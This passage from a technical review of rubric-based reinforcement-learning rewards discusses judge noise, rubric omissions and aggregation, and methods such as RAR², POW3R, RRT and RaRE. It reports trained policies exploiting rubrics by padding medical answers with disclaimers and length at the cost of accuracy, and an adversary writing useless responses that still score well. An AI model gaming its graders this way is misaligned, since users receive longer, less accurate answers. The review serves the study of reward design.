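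The correlations come from a few runs with one family of policies, so they do not show that the gap would work elsewhere. The gap also cannot detect what the rubric omits, because it compares the policy only with responses written to satisfy the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, yet in medicine, judges without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one.

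### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect judge would prevent all the errors described so far, but it could still give a poor reward if the rubric omits something important. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, give a rough idea of how often looseness and omissions can be exploited. They showed an adversary model a model-written rubric and had it write the most useless response that would still score well. The attack counted as a success unless an honest response outscored the adversary's by at least 0.2.

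Of the 12,147 successful attacks in medicine, law, finance and science, a third contained wrong content that no criterion penalised. Another third depended on how one reads a loosely worded criterion, such as one beginning "mentions that", which a bare keyword may satisfy. The proportions could be different in ordinary training, where the policy is not given the rubric or instructed to be useless.

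Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions in the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The three panel models compared its responses with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. Errors by the training judge cannot fully explain this reversal, because the panel also favoured the trained policy when it applied the rubric itself.

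The ratings that the panel gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric in effect applied a second rubric with different priorities. Their instructions were to rate conciseness among other qualities, count false claims, and rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. The drop in factual correctness is the best reason to call the trained policy worse, since few people would accept more errors in exchange for completeness.

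The likely explanation is an imbalance in the rubrics. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what they require. Those that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that guard against faults, such as incorrect statements, carried only 8.6%. Listing what a good response should contain is easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria against faults that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%; a disclaimer fits at the end of almost any medical response. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

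The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. When the policy met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its response also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was essentially uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from the extra length. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also ran each setting only once.

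On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the weaker effects there with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight is on criteria that guard against faults. This balance cannot explain the smaller drop in the overall rating, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave the rating did not see them.

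### Missing criteria or the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger decline, measured with physician-written criteria and repeated over three training runs. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained on rubrics from the same public collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. One measure, coverage, is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. The other, appropriateness, is the score on the benchmark's 34 consensus criteria, which apply across many prompts and include whether a response states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

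Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. Most of the decline in appropriateness came early, with a repeat of the experiment showing a fall from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. In the studies by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, the reference judges' scores rose for about 200 steps before any decline, but those judges used prompt-specific rubrics, which may not capture this kind of loss.

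Both scores came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose agreement with physicians on the consensus criteria was almost as high as physicians' agreement with each other (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). Appropriateness also fell under two other judges, but by very different amounts (from 33.7 to 14.4 and from 78.0 to 69.8), so the direction of the change is better established than its size. The smaller drop came from a judge in the same model family as the training judge.

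The result does not hold in every field. When two judges compared responses without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine, in 65.7% and 93.6% of the decided pairs. In science they disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics omit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets a policy make up for missing one critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. A test before training, using responses to 300 clinical cases, supports the second explanation. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase changed it. Naming a rubric item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points.

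Further training runs tested the explanation by changing one part of the reward at a time:

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
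| Weighted sum, with one added criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |

These runs are causal evidence because they changed the reward and not just the grading. The lower length limit made responses 42% shorter but barely helped, so length is not the root of the problem. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, which shows that aggregation matters. Adding a criterion that requires a response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking recovered 8.2 points with the weighted sum still in place. Omission and aggregation therefore both contribute. Correcting both, by combining the added criterion with the overall rating, brought appropriateness to 44.1, still ten points below the untrained model. The benefit of the added criterion may not carry over to other tests, because it requires nearly the same thing as the consensus criteria.

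The added criterion was also loose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the training judge's "not met" verdicts on the untrained model's responses and found 52.0% of them unwarranted, yet the policy still improved. When a rubric omits an important quality, a vague criterion for it can be better than none, perhaps as long as the judge's errors do not consistently favour one kind of bad response.

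## Locating unstable criteria by repeating the judgement

A developer can look for ill-defined parts of a rubric by having the same judge grade the same response more than once. If the judge passes the response on one run and fails it on the next, any single verdict on it is partly due to chance. *The Stability Trap* (2026) measures a judge's consistency on yes-or-no questions as the share of repeated runs that return the same answer. This measurement needs no expert labels or second judge, so a developer can run it during training.

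How much verdicts vary when a judgement is repeated depends on the judge and its instructions. In *RAR²* (2026), Yin and colleagues at Tencent and three universities had three models grade the same 100 PRBench responses four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same total score all four times to 76% of the responses, Claude Opus 5 to 62% and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash to 40%. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tested several setups of a judge by repeating each one unchanged. The verdict changed on 2.0% of prompts under the steadiest setup and 21.2% under the least steady.

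Even a low rate of disagreement between repeated verdicts can change the order of the responses. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, repeated verdicts on medical responses agreed 94.6% of the time, but only 77.5% of the pairs of responses with different rewards kept their order. Responses to the same prompt often differ on just a few criteria, so one changed verdict can swap them.

### What a single verdict cannot reveal

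Developers usually collect only one verdict for each response and criterion. Suppose the judge grades four responses to the stent patient on one criterion and returns 1, 1, 0 and 0. The criterion may have separated two good responses from two bad ones, or the scores may be random.

Let q be the probability that the judge passes a particular response on any one run. If the judge separates the responses perfectly, q is 1, 1, 0 and 0. If it guesses, q is 0.5 for all four. The variance of the verdicts has two parts:

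variance of verdicts = variance of q between responses + average of q(1 − q)

The first part comes from lasting differences between responses, and the second is noise within each response. A judge that separates the responses perfectly gives 0.25 + 0, and one that guesses gives 0 + 0.25. With one verdict per response, a developer can observe only the sum, which is 0.25 for both judges. A second round of verdicts can distinguish them, because the perfect judge would return 1, 1, 0 and 0 again, while the guessing judge would repeat that pattern only one time in 16.

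If a judge reports a probability as well as a verdict, a single run can help identify which verdicts are unstable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran its decision model five times over the same test set, and only 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once. Every verdict that changed had an average pass probability between 0.4 and 0.6. When another judge in the same paper repeated 82 verdicts, 11 changed.

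### Separating noise from contrast

Yin and colleagues have the judge grade every response K times, with K set to 5 in training. They describe two ways to use the results. The simpler one, a moment estimate, needs only the number of passes n for each response:

noise = average of n(K − n) / (K(K − 1))

reliability = 1 − noise / (K × spread)

The spread is the sample variance of the responses' pass rates, n/K. The formula divides the noise by K because averaging K verdicts leaves only that fraction of the noise variance. A negative result counts as zero. Reliability therefore estimates how much of the variation in the average verdicts comes from lasting differences between the responses. Four responses judged five times might give these results:

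| Passes out of 5 | Noise | Spread | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.227 | 0.91 |
| 5, 5, 3, 0 | 0.075 | 0.223 | 0.93 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.3 | 0.013 | 0 |

In the second row, the pass rates are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.5. Their squared deviations add up to 0.68, so the spread is 0.68/3, or 0.227. The response with four passes and the response with one pass each add (4 × 1)/20, or 0.2, to the noise. The other two add nothing, so the average noise over the four responses is 0.1. Reliability is then 1 − 0.1/(5 × 0.227), or about 0.91.

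In the last row, noise alone would produce a spread of about 0.3/5, or 0.06. The observed spread is only 0.013, so the verdicts provide no evidence that the judge can tell these responses apart.

The third row could come from the criterion "considers the patient's location". The judge always passes a response that asks where the patient lives and one that lists the schedule for each region. It always fails one that offers only reassurance, and its verdict varies on one that only mentions regional differences. The same criterion could produce the last row if all four responses only mentioned such differences. Reliability therefore depends on both the criterion and the group of responses, much as an ill-defined area consists of pairs.

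With counts of 5, 5, 3 and 0, a criterion gets a high value and looks reliable, but its verdict on the third response is still arbitrary. To find such responses, a developer would have to look for split counts such as 3 out of 5.

### From an estimate to a filter

The moment estimate is rough when there are few responses, and it often falls to zero even for a criterion that does separate them. The main version of RAR² therefore fits a statistical model, the Beta-Binomial, to each criterion's pass counts. The model assumes that each response has its own pass probability q, drawn from a Beta distribution, and that its K verdicts are independent draws with that probability. Two numbers describe the distribution. The average pass probability is μ, and φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. If φ is close to 0, all responses have nearly the same q, and if φ is close to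 1, each q is close to 0 or 1. The two parts of the variance become

variance between responses = μ(1 − μ)φ

noise within responses = μ(1 − μ)(1 − φ)

Dividing the noise by K and taking the first part as a share of the total gives

reliability = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

For φ = 0.2, the reliability is 0.2 with one verdict and 0.56 with five. The average pass probability cancels out, so a criterion can be reliable even if few responses meet it. If 15 of 16 responses fail a criterion every time and the other passes every time, the filter keeps the criterion.

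With one verdict per response (K = 1), the probability of the data depends on μ but not on φ, so the reliability cannot be estimated from any number of responses. The probability depends on both parameters when K is at least 2.

The model starts from a prior, an initial assumption about μ and φ. It treats all values of μ as equally likely but favours small values of φ, so that a criterion needs evidence to count as reliable. The filter updates the prior with the verdicts and calculates the probability that reliability is at least one half, which for five verdicts means that φ is at least 1/6. If this probability is below 0.55, the filter drops the criterion for all responses to that prompt and divides the remaining points by the remaining weight. Otherwise the criterion keeps its full weight, even if nearly half of the variation in its average verdicts is noise.

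Under the prior alone, the probability that φ is at least 1/6 is (5/6)⁴, or 48%. This is below the 55% threshold, so the filter would drop a criterion with no evidence, but RAR² has a safeguard that keeps a criterion when the evidence is insufficient. It also keeps every criterion whose weight is 8 or more in absolute value, even if the verdicts are unstable. This weight rule prevents the filter from removing an essential safety requirement, but it leaves noise in the criteria that affect the reward most.

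### What the filter gained

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with 4 and 30 billion parameters on HealthBench, PRBench and $OneMillion-Bench, a set of 400 expert tasks from five professions. GPT-OSS-120B judged 16 responses per prompt. In the main comparison, the baseline policy's reward was the ordinary weighted average of five verdicts per criterion. Averaging already made this reward less noisy than one based on single verdicts, so any gain over the baseline should come from the filter.

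Averaged over three training runs, the filter raised the smaller policy's mean score on five test sets from 30.6% to 33.7%, and the larger policy's from 43.9% to 47.5%. On HealthBench, the gains were 3.5 and 4.6 points, several times the variation between runs. The same judge model graded both training and testing, so the scores alone don't show whether the filtered policies were better or merely suited this judge better.

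Several further runs with the smaller policy tested why the filter helped:

| Training reward | HealthBench | PRBench, not Hard | PRBench, Hard | OneMillion, global | OneMillion, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.2 | 39.6 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 25.1 |
| Random removal | 43.1 | 38.9 | 12.3 | 19.3 | 22.7 |
| Filter by moment estimate | 48.7 | 42.6 | 20.4 | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Full model, threshold 0.40 | 46.7 | 40.1 | 18.9 | 24.0 | 25.3 |
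| Full model, threshold 0.55 | 49.7 | 43.0 | 20.8 | 26.1 | 29.0 |
| Full model, threshold 0.70 | 44.6 | 39.5 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 24.8 |

Removing the same share of criteria at random lowered every score, so the filter did not help merely by reducing the number of criteria. But this control was harsher than the filter in one respect, because it removed criteria from each prompt before training and never restored them, whereas the filter decides again for each new group of responses. A control that made a new random selection for each group would have better isolated the value of the reliability estimate.

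The filter based on the moment estimate is more informative because it also makes a separate decision for each group. It achieved between 70% and 92% of the full model's gain, depending on the test. Most of the benefit therefore comes from simply comparing noise with contrast, which a developer could do with the arithmetic in the earlier table.

The filter's effect depends on the threshold. At 0.40, it removed under 2% of the criteria and raised scores by at most 0.6 points. At 0.70, it removed about 26% on HealthBench and 12% on the other two benchmarks, and every score was slightly lower than with the unfiltered reward. Yin and colleagues chose 0.55 because the removal rate rises sharply at about 0.70. They trained with only three thresholds, so the useful range could be narrow, and another judge or rubric might need a different value.

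Yin and colleagues call a criterion unstable if its noise exceeds 0.05, which roughly means that the judge contradicts itself on more than a quarter of the responses. By this measure, over 40% of the criteria on HealthBench were unstable during training. The filter leaves many of them in the reward because they separate the responses by more than the remaining noise.

Scores stopped improving at about five verdicts. Moving from five to seven required 40% more judging and changed performance by at most 0.54%. The filter needs only enough verdicts to recognise an unstable criterion. Reproducing a judge's usual verdict can take more. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where a judge chose between two responses, a majority vote needed an average of 11 trials to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-trial result.

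Yin and colleagues report that RAR² added only 1.6% to training time on HealthBench and 2.9% on PRBench, because the judge can produce the five verdicts in parallel. If the baseline also collected five verdicts, as in the main comparison, these figures measure only the time added by the filter. Collecting five verdicts instead of one raises the number of gradings by the full rubric from 256 to 1,280 for a training step with 16 prompts and 16 responses to each. The judge ran on 16 graphics processors, twice as many as the smaller policy needed for training.

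The strongest evidence that the filter improved the policy is a blind comparison by experts. They saw responses from the filtered and unfiltered versions of the smaller policy in random order, and preferred the filtered version on 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the unfiltered one on 9, with 19 ties. On PRBench, they preferred the filtered version 79 to 18, with 3 ties. The experts did not use a rubric or the training judge, so exploitation of that judge cannot explain their preferences. The comparison covered only one policy size.

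### Methods that rely on contrast alone

Other methods also adapt the reward to the policy's current responses, but without repeating the judgement. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that all responses in a group received the same verdict on about half of the criteria, so those criteria could not affect the advantages. Between 17% and 26% of criteria were passed by all responses, and between 20% and 33% were failed by all. The same problem occurred with highly weighted criteria.

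Their method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria that currently separate the responses. It calculates the standard deviation of each criterion's verdicts and compares it with the average in the same category, such as completeness:

factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × (criterion's standard deviation / category average)

POW3R multiplies the criterion's original weight by this factor, which it keeps between 0.67 and 1.5 and changes gradually. The total weight of each category stays the same. On the hard HealthBench prompts, a four-billion-parameter Qwen policy reached 32.7% with POW3R, 29.6% with a fixed weighted sum and 30.5% with equal category weights. In a separate test with images, POW3R reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps.

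POW3R's weakness is that it can give an unclear criterion more weight than a clear one, because a verdict's standard deviation is largest when half of the responses pass, and a judge that guesses passes about half. For example, two criteria might have equal weights in one category, with 16 responses in the group. One criterion is so unclear that the judge guesses and passes eight responses. The other is clear, and only one response meets it. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.24, which give factors of 1.17 and 0.83, so the unclear criterion ends up with 42% more weight. With repeated verdicts, RAR² would probably drop the unclear criterion and keep the clear one.

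Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors by the judge would carry over into the weights. The example shows that random errors can too. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, POW3R beat the unfiltered average on every test but scored below RAR². The gap was largest when the judge used little reasoning, with RAR² scoring 6.7% higher on HealthBench and 12.2% higher on PRBench in relative terms. This is consistent with the idea that a noisier judge misleads POW3R more.

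Rubric Response Theory (RRT), the method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrows from the statistics of school tests. It treats criteria as test questions and assumes that each response has a single overall quality z. The probability that the response meets a criterion is

P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of passing, and a sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. For b = 0 and a = 2, a response of quality 1 passes 98% of the time and one of quality −1 passes 2% of the time. If a is 0.2, the figures are 58% and 42%, so a verdict on that criterion is weak evidence of quality. A small network estimates a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and new verdicts update it during training. The reward is the value of z that best fits all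 the verdicts on a response and a prior that favours average quality.

This can reduce the influence of an unstable criterion, because random verdicts do not correlate with the verdicts on the other criteria. But the verdicts on a clear criterion may not correlate with them either if it measures a separate quality. In the original stent group, the only response that asked for the patient's location gave no interval. RRT might treat asking about location as weak evidence of quality, even though the rubric's author considered it most important. The paper limits the method to rubrics whose criteria all measure one quality.

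To compare the methods under noise, a simulation in the same paper flipped some verdicts on a fixed 30% of the criteria and measured how similar the resulting advantages were to those from clean verdicts with equal weights. At a noise level of 0.20 on medical prompts, the similarity was 47.7% for the rubric's ordinary weights, 44.1% for POW3R and 55.7% for a version of RRT fitted separately to each rubric. POW3R also did worse than the ordinary weights on the other three datasets. RRT lost its lead when the errors favoured longer responses on all criteria, because such errors push many verdicts in the same direction and the model can attribute them to quality.

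In training, RRT's average score with a four-billion-parameter policy was 1.7 points above that of the ordinary weighted sum and 0.8 above POW3R's. Two other policies gained almost nothing, and there was only one training run per condition. RRT's clearer advantage is that it can work with fewer verdicts, whereas RAR² improves the reward by collecting more. When the judge assessed only the half of the criteria that RRT selected, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary training with the full rubric.

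### Steady verdicts can be wrong

A developer could get nearly the same verdict from repeated runs of a judge by using greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next word or piece of a word instead of sampling at random. Yin and colleagues found that this made the verdicts steadier but lowered their agreement with experts by more than 15% on both HealthBench and PRBench, compared with ordinary sampling with a high level of reasoning. They therefore kept the random sampling and filtered out the unstable criteria.

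Greedy decoding would also make the filter useless. If the five verdicts are always identical, the measured noise is zero, and any criterion that separates the responses has a reliability of 1, even if its wording is unclear.

The same happens when an ordinary judge has a fixed but mistaken reading. In the earlier stent group where the judge always accepted a remark about regional guidelines as a question about location, the pass counts would be 5, 5, 5 and 0. The reliability would be 1, so the filter would keep the criterion and the undeserved credit would remain. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that when a judge repeats an error on the same response, the statistics count the error as a real difference between responses. Repetition can therefore find only random errors, but comparing different judges can expose some systematic ones.

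### The reported agreement with experts

Yin and colleagues recognise that reliability does not measure correctness, and they offer agreement with human experts as evidence that the remaining verdicts are accurate. They sampled 100 training examples from each of two benchmarks and had experts label every pair of a response and a criterion. With RAR², agreement was above 95% for all four judges tested. For GPT-OSS-120B on PRBench, the results were as follows:

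| Share of all pairs | No filter | RAR² |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts both pass | 23.89% | 26.84% |
| Judge and experts both fail | 48.33% | 55.43% |
| One passes, the other fails | 27.78% | 1.76% |
| Filter, experts or both drop the pair | – | 15.97% |

Dropping pairs cannot explain this improvement. The filter dropped 15.06% of pairs, and even if every one had been an error, 12.72% of all pairs would still be errors, not 1.76%. The shares in the first two rows also rose by a total of about ten percentage points, but dropping pairs can only lower those shares because it never turns a wrong verdict into a right one. For the same reason, dropping cannot explain the figures for the other three judges on PRBench.

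Either the judge's verdicts or the experts' labels must therefore have changed between the two columns. The filter does not alter verdicts. Running the judge again could change some of them at random, but there is no reason to expect nearly all of those changes to be corrections. The labels are more likely to have changed. Two experts labelled each pair as pass or fail for the unfiltered method, and as pass, fail or drop for RAR², with a third expert settling disagreements. The extra option would explain why some disputed pairs moved to the last row, but not why so many others became agreements.

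The experts' labels also vary with the judge, although Yin and colleagues say they used the same pairs throughout. In the comparison without the filter, the experts passed 38.02% of the pairs for GPT-OSS-120B but 35.96% for Claude Opus 5. Whether a response meets a criterion should not depend on which model is judging it. If the experts labelled the pairs anew for each comparison and could see the judge's verdicts, those verdicts may have influenced them. The description of the protocol does not mention hiding the verdicts, though Yin and colleagues do say that in the preference test the experts did not know which method produced each response.

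Yin and colleagues note that most of the gain comes from fewer confusions between pass and fail, but they do not explain how a filter could cause this. The figure of over 95% is therefore not good evidence that the retained verdicts are correct. The greedy-decoding result depends on labels from the same protocol, so its size is uncertain too. A fair test would use one fixed set of labels from experts who had not seen any judge's verdicts.

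## Locating disputed responses by comparing judges

Adding a second judge may reveal a mistake that the first judge makes every time, which rerunning the first judge cannot do. If one judge counts a remark about regional guidelines as a question about the stent patient's location and the other does not, their ratings of the response will differ, even if each judge gives the same verdict on every run.

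In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) built a training reward from comparisons between judges, a method they call RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles). They first measured how much the choice of a single judge matters by training Qwen3-4B-Base on the same medical prompts and rubrics under five different judges. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the English part of HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The choice of judge therefore changed the score by up to 0.043, slightly more than the 0.039 gained by training with the worst judge.

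### Reading confidence from rating probabilities

RaRE uses implicit aggregation, with one overall rating from 1 to 5. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token. At the point where the judge writes its rating, it therefore has a probability for each of the five digits, and some providers let developers read these. RaRE rescales the five probabilities to add up to 1 and calculates, for each judge,

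expected rating E = Σ k · p(k)

variance V = Σ (k − E)² · p(k)

weight = 1 / (1 + V)

Here k runs from 1 to 5 and p(k) is the probability of rating k. The reward is the weighted average of the judges' expected ratings, divided by 5.

Suppose one judge is nearly sure of its rating and the other is torn between the two extremes:

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.9 on 4, 0.1 on 5 | 0.5 on 1, 0.5 on 5 |
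| Expected rating | 4.1 | 3 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 4 |
| Weight | 0.92 | 0.20 |

The combined rating is (0.92 × 4.1 + 0.20 × 3) / (0.92 + 0.20), or about 3.90, which gives a reward of 0.78. A plain average of the expected ratings would be 3.55. If each judge had returned one digit, the second judge's rating would have been 1 or 5 by chance, and averaging it with a 4 from the first judge would have given 2.5 or 4.5.

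The second judge is as undecided as the scale allows, so weights can only range from 0.2 to 1. Milder indecision has little effect, since a judge split evenly between 3 and 4 has a variance of 0.25 and keeps a weight of 0.8. The expected ratings may matter more than the weights, because they can separate two responses that would both have received a 4.

A judge that is confident but wrong, such as one that always credits the remark about regional guidelines, still gets nearly full weight.

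### Neutralising disputed responses

The second part of RaRE deals with judges that contradict each other. It measures

disagreement = (highest rating − lowest rating) / 4

and masks a response if the result exceeds a threshold. In the medical runs the threshold was 0.30, or a gap of 1.2 points. RaRE replaces the reward of a masked response with the average reward of the unmasked responses in its group, which makes its advantage zero.

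For example, suppose two equally confident judges rate four responses to the stent patient, and only the first judge accepts the remark about regions:

| Response | Ratings | Average reward | Advantage | Reward with mask | Advantage with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks where the patient lives | 4 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 1.23 |
| 2. Gives an interval, notes regional differences | 5 and 3 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.533 | 0 |
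| 3. Gives an interval only | 3 and 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 4. Offers general reassurance only | 1 and 1 | 0.2 | −1.63 | 0.2 | −1.54 |

Averaging reinforces the second response as much as the first. RaRE masks the second response without deciding which judge is right, so the update neither reinforces nor penalizes it, and its disputed rating no longer affects the group's mean.

The mask detects disagreement between judges, while the weights account for each judge's own uncertainty. In the earlier example, the expected ratings of 4.1 and 3 differ by only 1.1 points, so the response would not be masked even though one judge is undecided. The low weight of that judge would then limit its influence.

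### What each mechanism gained

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, one of the training judges, to grade the HealthBench responses. They later had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade most of them:

| Training reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 0.322 | – |
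| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with mask | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted with mask | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Plain averaging scored between the two judges it combined. Weighting alone did slightly worse than either of its judges. The full method scored 0.364, which is 0.025 above the best single judge, and it still led by 0.023 under the second grader. The mask without the weights initially scored higher than any single judge, but it fell below DeepSeek alone under GLM-5.3-Flash.

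The table does not compare the mechanisms on the same pair of judges, because Gemini's interface does not provide the probabilities the weights require. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, neither mechanism helped without the other. Combining the mask with whole-number ratings gave 0.295, well below either judge alone.

Liu and colleagues call the mask the most important part of the method. On this pair, however, removing the mask from the full method lowered the score by 0.034, while replacing the probability-based ratings with whole numbers lowered it by 0.069. The mask also added little when GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek was used only to identify disputes, raising the score from 0.339 to 0.342.

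Two cheap judges can cost less than one expensive judge. The judging for one RaRE run of 6,400 responses cost $4.46. A run with GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42, and its policy scored 0.335.

### How stable the results are

The results for different thresholds are hard to explain. The first column comes from a subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, and the others from halves of the two benchmarks reserved for choosing the threshold:

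| Threshold | Gemini and DeepSeek, HealthBench | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, HealthBench | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.314 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| 0.15 | 0.251 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.301 | 0.235 | – |
| 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.365 | 0.362 |
| 0.35 | 0.273 | 0.337 | – |
| 0.40 | – | – | 0.380 |
| 0.45 | – | – | 0.356 |
| 0.50 | – | – | 0.374 |

In the middle column, lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 reduced the score by 0.130. The change affects only responses on which the judges' ratings differ by 1.0 to 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strict mask removes too much of the training signal. But the best science run masked about 24% of responses, while the run at 0.15 in the first column masked only 14% and scored poorly.

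Chance differences between training runs are a more likely explanation, and the first column has some evidence of this. Those judges gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so their disagreement could only be a multiple of 1/9 (0.11, 0.22, 0.33 and so on). Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 therefore both mask exactly the responses with a gap of three points or more. If the program followed the published formula, the two runs used the same rule, yet their scores differ by 0.029, which is more than RaRE's lead over the best single judge.

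A test of the weights supports the same conclusion. When Liu and colleagues weighted each judge by its highest single probability instead of 1/(1 + V), the score on the 1,000 prompts fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266. In the worked example, this change would lower the combined rating only from 3.90 to 3.71. Such a small change in the reward seems unlikely to cause that drop in score by itself.

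The published confidence intervals for HealthBench reflect only the choice of test prompts, so they do not settle the matter. Liu and colleagues report repeated training runs only for science. Averaged over five of these runs, RaRE scored 0.412 on the half of GPQA Diamond reserved for testing, and the best single judge scored 0.406. The difference is less than one of the 99 questions in that half, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is not statistically significant. They also tested one policy per method on all 198 questions in ten different answer orders. RaRE reached 39.3% and the two best single judges reached 38.4%, which was not a significant difference either.

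### What a disputed rating conceals

The mask treats every large disagreement as unreliable, even when one judge has noticed something important. Suppose three responses to the stent patient get a 4 from both judges. A fourth advises the patient to stop taking anti-clotting drugs early, which could be dangerous. One judge misses this and gives it a 5, while the other gives it a 1. If the judges are equally confident, their average is 3 and the response gets an advantage of −1.73, so training discourages it. With the mask, all four rewards become equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues warn of this risk and recommend a separate safety audit of policies trained this way.

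RaRE also flags a response under the whole rubric, without identifying the criterion at fault. Two judges could agree on every criterion and still give different ratings because they weight the same failure differently. Their disagreements could also cancel out. If one judge credits only the location and the other only the interval, both might give a 3, and the mask would find no dispute. To find the ill-defined part of the rubric, a developer would need each judge's verdict on each criterion.

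Even then, the comparison would not explain the disagreement, which may come from unclear wording or from one judge's leniency.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer can send a response to a better judge when the reward model is uncertain, instead of discarding it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, using an ordinary reward model and DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model. Their reward model compares two responses and produces an uncertainty score, which is higher for pairs less like the roughly 7,000 human-labelled pairs it was trained on. If the score exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 makes the comparison.

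Xu and colleagues deliberately left out another form of uncertainty, which arises when human preferences are nearly even. More training data would not remove it, and they expected little benefit from a stronger judge on such pairs. The same reasoning applies to an ill-defined area of a rubric, where a stronger judge can choose a reading but the text still does not determine a verdict.

They compared this routing with sending the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random. RM-Bench is a test built to expose reward models that prefer style over content:

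| Share of RM-Bench pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty score therefore identified pairs on which the stronger judge was especially useful. These pairs also took longer to judge. When 44.1% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, the whole test took 3,007 seconds if those pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 2,615 seconds if they were chosen at random. It took 5,642 seconds when DeepSeek-R1 judged every pair.

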